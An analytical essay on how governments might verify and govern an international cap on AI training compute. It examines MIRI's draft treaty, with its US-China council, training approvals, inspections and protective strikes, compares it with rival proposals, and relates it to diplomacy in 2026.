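In 2026 people at the companies that such tools would restrain also called for them. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a request called Pacing the Frontier, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown and were not asking for one yet. A week later, when the request had more than 1,300 signatures, the American congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) endorsed it in *STATEMENT*.

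The companies wanted international tools because, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), none of them could risk slowing down alone. The American government could already stop a company at home. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks earlier that year to comply with export controls. But Washington had no dependable way to confirm that a Chinese company had stopped too.

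In September, a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the companies to agree on a common pace that third parties could verify. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said that development needed to slow down, but Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles. On 21 September, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and make verification possible. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the United States and China were not among the signatories, and a cap would mean little without them.

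Even with better tools, a government will have to decide how much certainty to demand before it accepts a limit. During the negotiations for a ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered up to three inspections a year and the United States wanted at least seven. Seismologists could estimate how many explosions would be missed with each number of inspections, but the United States had to judge how many it could tolerate. In 1963 the two governments banned the tests they could detect from a distance and left out underground ones. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons.

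MIRI's draft would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each member state. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a single missed violation could do and whether a government fears the technology more than it fears its rivals. A government that does not want a cap on computing power can always call the inspections inadequate by demanding more certainty than they can provide.

Governments could follow the example of the 1963 test ban and begin with clusters of more than 10,000 chips, most of which they can already find. Scher and colleagues at MIRI considered starting with the largest sites and working downwards, but they saw a risk that states would use the time to hide chips. They also have less room for compromise than the 1963 negotiators, who could accept some undetected tests, because MIRI believes that one undetected superintelligence could kill everyone.

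## Who would govern an AI inspection body

Somebody has to decide where inspectors go, what counts as a violation and when the limits end. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, the United States and China would make nearly all of these decisions together. They would accept the same limits as the other members, who would have very little say in applying them.

| Question | United States and China | Other members |
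|---|---|---|
| Whom do the limits bind? (Articles IV–VIII) | Both | All |
| Who decides? (Articles III and XIV) | Both must agree, and each has a veto | No vote on the Council |
| Who supplies information? (Articles IX and X) | They run their own checks and receive everything the technical staff learn | They report, and can use any intelligence of their own |
| Who can punish? (Articles XI and XII) | Both must agree on a finding, but each may also act alone | Each may act alone, if it is able to |
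| Who can end the limits? (Articles XIV and XV) | Both must agree | They can only leave, at a high price |

### A council of two

Article III would create a technical body and an Executive Council to supervise it. The technical body would track chips, check how data centres use them and decide which research to restrict. The United States and China would be the Council's only founding members. Together they would set policy, adopt and fund the budget, and appoint the technical body's director-general for a four-year term, renewable once. The Council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

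This arrangement would protect a director-general better than the chemical weapons organisation protected José Bustani, since Washington would need Beijing's agreement to recall one mid-term. But either government could refuse to reappoint a director-general after four years, and each might pay half the budget. A director-general who wanted a second term would have good reason not to offend either government.

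The director-general could change the limits on training, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research without waiting for the Council if delay would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. It is unclear whether the United States or China could veto it sooner, because Article III gives them a general veto over the technical body and makes no exception for emergencies.

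Other members would each send a representative to the division that classifies research. The Council could invite some of them to join its debates but not to vote. They could also attend a review conference every three years, request inspections and suggest amendments, but the Council would not have to do what they asked.

Scher and colleagues write that their Council emulates the "Board of Governors" of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That board belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and none of its members has a veto. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are a closer match, but even they need four other votes to pass a resolution.

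### Permission to train

The ban on training with more than 10²⁴ operations would apply to everyone. For training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, Article IV requires American and Chinese inspectors to be on site and to approve the project in writing before it starts. Either can refuse or demand changes.

A Brazilian university that wanted to train a Portuguese language model with 10²³ operations would have to show its code and data to the technical body, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for inspectors representing the United States and China to sign off. Article IV does not require the inspectors to give reasons for refusing. Brazil would have no corresponding right over a project in California or Shenzhen.

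The same rule would constrain the United States severely, because American companies would need China's approval for every project of this size. By contrast, under the 1987 missile treaty, Soviet inspectors in Utah could check what left the factory but had no say in what it made.

Article IV also contains an exception that could favour the United States and China. The technical body may permit training above the treaty's limit for uses such as medical technology, or for anything else the director-general considers safe, and only those two countries could veto its decision. If they agreed to build a larger model together and the director-general accepted that it was safe, the treaty would allow it and no other member could block it.

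American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in organisations that seemed risky. The draft would also require the technical body to give both governments everything it received or produced, unfiltered, whereas Hans Blix refused to pass intelligence from Iraq to any government. The two governments would draw on their intelligence services for their own verification efforts, so a Japanese company's register of chips could end up with both American and Chinese intelligence.

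The Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would have a vote on this limit, but Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, would not. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement, much as it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That may be the only practical way to include Taiwan, but it would give China some control over Taiwan's most important industry.

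### Could either power block an inspection of itself?

Under Article X, either the United States or China could block a challenge inspection. Any member could request one, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus, and no clause in the draft stops a government from voting on an inspection of its own territory. If China suspected a secret data centre in Nevada, the United States could withhold its consent.

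Even if the Council approved an inspection, the inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors. To prevent delays, the technical body would keep lists of acceptable inspectors, but a reluctant government could still argue over names.

Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but made them easier to stop. An inspection under the convention goes ahead unless a three-quarters vote stops it, whereas under the draft an objection from either of two parties would be enough. India would have no vote, so it could not block an inspection. It would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's decision.

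If the United States blocked an inspection, China would still have satellites, informants and access to declared American data centres, and it could refuse to approve any American training project until the United States opened the site. The United States could do the same to China, so each would have some power to enforce the agreement against the other, as the superpowers did under the missile treaty. This works only while both still want permission to train. A government that had decided to build a superintelligence in secret would care little about losing approval for small, legal models.

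Third countries would have much less protection. If Japan suspected both powers of cheating, it could not get either one inspected, and it would have no training approvals to withhold.

### Strikes, amendments and leaving

A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that did not settle the matter, the Council could demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII. The Council acts by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

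But Article XII would let a member act without waiting for the Council. If it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, it could sabotage the computers, seize the chips or, as a last resort, bomb the site. The other members would agree in advance not to retaliate against a proportionate attack or treat it as aggression. The attacker would have to explain its aims publicly and could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

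Barbados would have the same formal right to attack as the United States, but few countries could disable a distant data centre, and no country could safely bomb one in the United States or China.

When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998, other governments could at least object that the Security Council had not authorised it. Under Article XII, they would have given up part of that objection by joining the treaty. Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty contains, so it is better to set out the conditions for doing so. They may be right that clear rules would deter some cheating, but the rules would also make it politically easier for a strong state to use force.

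The draft would also let the two powers change the treaty for everyone. Under Article XIV, amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agrees on them. Other members would see the text, but the amendments would not need their ratification, so a country could later be bound by terms quite different from those it accepted when it joined.

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the limits, such as years of success in making AI safe and broad agreement among experts that the methods work, but the articles do not include them. Both powers would have to agree to lift the limits, so each would have a reverse veto, like the one that kept sanctions on Iraq.

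A member would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving. During that time it would have to disable or hand over its larger clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still face attack afterwards. A country leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty has to give only three months' notice, and that treaty doesn't require it to give up its reactors. The stricter terms follow from MIRI's view of the danger, since a country could otherwise join, collect chips and leave. They would also apply to the United States and China, but it is hard to see who could make either comply.

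### The case for putting two states in charge

Scher and colleagues argue that their Council reflects how power is already distributed. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, and no limit can work unless both accept it. A small Council could also respond quickly as AI changes, since two members can reach consensus more easily than the five on the Control Commission could after 1923.

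They also say that the Council could grow, and deliberately leave open which countries should join. They expect states with military strength, wealth or some control over the chip supply to bargain for seats.

Their strongest argument is that, without a treaty, a private company would probably build superintelligence. Perhaps one to ten people would then control it, or, if nobody could, everyone might die. An unequal council looks tolerable compared with either outcome. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction enough to justify their treaty.

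The argument from power explains why the United States and China would insist on a veto over limits on themselves, but not why they alone should approve a Brazilian project or why other members should accept amendments without ratifying them. The five permanent members of the Security Council are powerful too, but ten elected members also vote on its decisions.

Enlarging the Council would make it represent more people, but under the consensus rule, every new member could block an inspection of itself. If France and India joined, four countries would have that protection instead of two. To avoid this, the drafters would have to change the voting rule as well as the number of seats.

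Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to join, some because they come to fear superintelligence and others because they want chips, which only members could buy. They also mention sanctions for countries that still refuse. This would be a clear case of what Lloyd Gruber calls go-it-alone power. Countries could no longer develop AI without permission, so joining would not prove that a country was better off than before.

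In a conference version of the paper, Scher and colleagues cite a call, signed by tens of thousands of people, to prohibit superintelligence until it has "strong public buy-in" and meets other conditions. Under their treaty, people in most countries would have no vote, even through their governments, on whether it had that buy-in.

### A nuclear-style agency, or a club of allies

In 2023, the UN Secretary-General, the Pope and several others proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Belfield develops the idea in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). His proposed agency would set safety standards, check that developers followed them, and help countries share the benefits of AI. He wants governments to know about large training projects, assess the risks beforehand, and have independent experts test the results, but unlike MIRI,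 he does not want to stop the development of more capable models.

The agency would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes. It would begin by comparing companies' published promises with what they did, and add data centre inspections later. Belfield cites the nuclear agency as evidence that this gradual approach can succeed, since 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to it. But he notes that the nuclear agency took thirteen years to agree on its standard inspection arrangement. If the computing needed for a given level of AI kept falling to a third of its previous level each year, it would fall by a factor of about 1.6 million in thirteen years. The trend may well slow, but an AI agency could not take that long to write its rules.

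A nuclear-style board would give smaller countries votes, which MIRI's Council would not, but it would not by itself give the agency power over companies. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed whether 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use could work for AI. One was the list of material that every nuclear site must submit. The AI equivalent would be a confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre. Krawec rates this unlikely to work soon, because there is no central body to make companies report.

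Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement to create the missing pressure to comply. A country could buy large numbers of advanced chips only if the agency certified that it followed the rules. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers, compared with at least six for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control, so the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could run the scheme almost alone.

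Belfield thinks China would probably stay out of the agency, because it objects to American chip controls and because the United States and its allies fear Chinese spying. China could still get chips if it accepted the rules and let the agency check that it was following them. Belfield reasonably presents this as better than a ban that China could do nothing to lift. But China would have to let a body run by its rivals inspect its data centres, even though it has not lost a war, as Germany had when it accepted similar inspections in the 1920s.

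The allied plan would constrain the United States in one way that MIRI's plan would not. The Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean governments could withhold equipment or cooperation, so Washington would have to keep them content. But the plan would mostly entrench the allies' lead over other countries. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training projects in a joint venture with companies, so the countries deciding who could buy chips would also own the most advanced models. He acknowledges that critics might call the chip agreement unfair and arrogant, as they have called the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it.

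Belfield wrote in September 2024 that Chinese independence in chips was years or even decades away. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones despite the export controls. An agreement without China could slow Chinese developers, but it could not support a worldwide cap, because the United States would not stop its own companies while Chinese companies continued.

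### Alarms instead of accusations

Governments are reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful friend, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues want inspections to depend less on governments. They propose a new organisation that would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with anything companies volunteered. Signs of unusual computing would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation.

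The model for this network is the one that monitors for nuclear explosions from 337 facilities around the world. The AI network would produce more false alarms, because a forbidden training project is harder to recognise than an explosion. If it monitored 1,000 large data centres and each produced one false alarm every 100 months, inspectors would have about 120 false alarms a year to investigate. Making the trigger less sensitive, so that each site produced one every 1,000 months, would reduce the total to 12 a year, but the network would also miss more real violations.

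Whoever chose the setting would therefore have much of the power that MIRI's Council would have over challenge inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the setting, and who controls it, to later work. If the United States and China could veto a more sensitive trigger, each could protect itself without blocking a particular inspection. But they would have to choose the setting before they knew which sites it would expose, which would make it harder to shield one secret project.

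### Using the system without governing it

A country with few chips has more reason to worry about who will control the computers it rents than about a cap. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research showing that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with AI chips. The United States and China together have 49 such regions, and the rest of the world has 52. Many other countries depend on models with published weights, whose smaller versions can run on ordinary servers.

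Gomes supports checks built into chips, but warns that they could become infrastructure that developing countries "can use but cannot govern". Whoever controlled the checks could use them to watch legitimate research, hurt a commercial competitor or cut off a government for political reasons. He suggests that regional bodies such as the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the South American trade bloc Mercosur certify compliance and handle disputes. A command to switch off a chip would need digital signatures from several parties, so no single government could do it alone. Nuclear weapons already have locks that need more than one authorised person. Every such command to a chip would be kept in a tamper-evident record for outside auditors, and civic groups would have seats on the oversight body.

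Gomes's initial rules would require developers to record large training projects and prevent unauthorised copying of the most capable models, but they would not restrict what anyone could train. That makes broad participation easier to accept. If many governments must approve before a chip is shut off, a few can protect an ally by withholding approval. Gomes mainly fears misuse of the controls, so for him the resulting delay is often useful, but for MIRI it might be fatal.

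### Diplomacy in the autumn of 2026

The United States already controls much of the world's access to AI chips without asking an international council. On 19 November 2026 it began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), one of these developers, Moonshot, expects to take a year or more between major releases, twice as long as before, if it loses this access completely.

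This changes what the United States would give up by joining a treaty. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would normally approve chip sales between members, including sales from the United States to China. Washington could still block its companies from selling, but it would find it harder to justify a ban on sales to a country that had admitted inspectors. China would have to stop its most ambitious developers and might still not get the chips.

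After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its own account, China said AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

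Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their proposed treaty in stages, starting in a similar way with a joint declaration and secure channels between officials. Limits and tests of inspection methods come only in the third stage, and the two governments have announced nothing that goes that far. They also have not offered other countries a place in the talks.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, whose agreement a cap would need, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

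Two weeks later, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a "globally inclusive" framework with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested starting with common safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also said that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026). His proposal is much closer to a nuclear-style board than to a council of two, but he cannot make the United States or China accept it.

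The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants wanted international support for keeping the most advanced models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of AI processors that would guarantee countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

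MIRI's draft could allow such a pool, but the countries would have little control over it. A Caribbean pool of 100 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility, and any training project that kept it busy for much more than a day would need American and Chinese approval. In Barbados, the countries asked for both safety and access, and it would be hard to persuade them to join a treaty that offered only supervision.

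In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to share Chinese experience and products with developing countries. He presented it as a way to cooperate on AI and did not offer to admit foreign inspectors. China can therefore appeal to countries that resent American chip controls without yet having to accept limits on its own developers.

### Four changes and what they would cost

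Several changes to MIRI's draft would give other countries more protection while keeping inspection. But each would give the United States or China a reason to refuse the treaty, or would make the limits easier to evade.

**Seats for states subject to limits.** Countries that host monitored data centres or make chips could elect members to the Council. The voting rule for inspections would matter at least as much as the seats. The nine-member council below is an invented example.

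| Rule for a challenge inspection of the United States | What would stop it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft: two members, consensus | An American objection | Either power can protect itself |
| Five members, consensus | Any one objection | Every new member can protect itself too |
| Two members, but the suspected state cannot vote | A Chinese objection | China could search American sites for secrets, up to 20 times a year |
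| Nine members, with six of the other eight needed to stop it | Six objections | The United States might refuse to join |
| The chemical weapons rule | 31 objections out of 41 | No member has ever requested an inspection |

The nine-member rule looks the most promising, because neither an accused power nor a single ally could stop an inspection. China could not order one against general opposition either. But more governments would see sensitive information, so the two powers might trust the Council less. West Germany's seat helped it change the limits it was under when they became a burden, but its partners wanted it to be stronger, whereas the United States and China do not want that for each other.

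An AI treaty could set equal limits by requiring companies to retire their largest models, as the Washington Naval Treaty required the leading powers to scrap ships. This would remove the advantage the draft leaves to the owners of old models. But it would also take useful services away from many people, and inspectors could not prove that a company had deleted every copy. Letting other countries train models up to the level of the old ones would be fairer to latecomers but would spread the abilities the treaty was supposed to contain.

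An easier step would be to let inspectors from any member, chosen by lot from the technical body's staff, approve training projects. Projects in Brazil would then go through the same procedure as projects in California. The United States and China would probably accept this only for projects elsewhere, because they would still want to check each other's projects themselves.

The inspectors need a way to find suspicious sites without relying on American or Chinese intelligence. Krawec recommends a public database of news reports, company announcements, scientific papers and other open sources, modelled on one that nuclear inspectors use. Independent researchers could start one without any government's permission. It would help a small country decide whether an accusation was plausible, but it would miss well-hidden sites.

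The organisation would also need inspectors with the expertise to understand what they found. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A staff of 100, about what the chemical weapons organisation has, would cost $8–13 million a year at inspectors' pay and $50–300 million at the companies' rates. Governments could afford this, but a member that paid a large share could gain influence by threatening to stop. Assessed contributions from all members would spread that influence, though poorer countries would then help pay some of the highest salaries in the public sector.

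Gomes recommends that controls expire unless governments renew them. But if renewal needed consensus, either power could end the treaty by refusing, as Russia ended the joint investigation in Syria. Renewal by two thirds of the members, with no veto, would prevent any single state from ending or prolonging the limits on its own.

MIRI considers any expiry date a risk. If a renewal vote failed, companies could resume training at once, and some governments might hide chips beforehand in case it did. The treaty could reduce this risk by keeping the cap permanent and putting the end date on the special rights of the United States and China instead. Their sole control of the Council and of training approvals could lapse at the second review conference, six years after the treaty began, unless two thirds of the members voted to continue it. The two powers would have those six years to persuade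 the others that they had used their authority fairly. Either could still threaten to leave as the date approached, and the other members would have no good response because the treaty depends on both powers.
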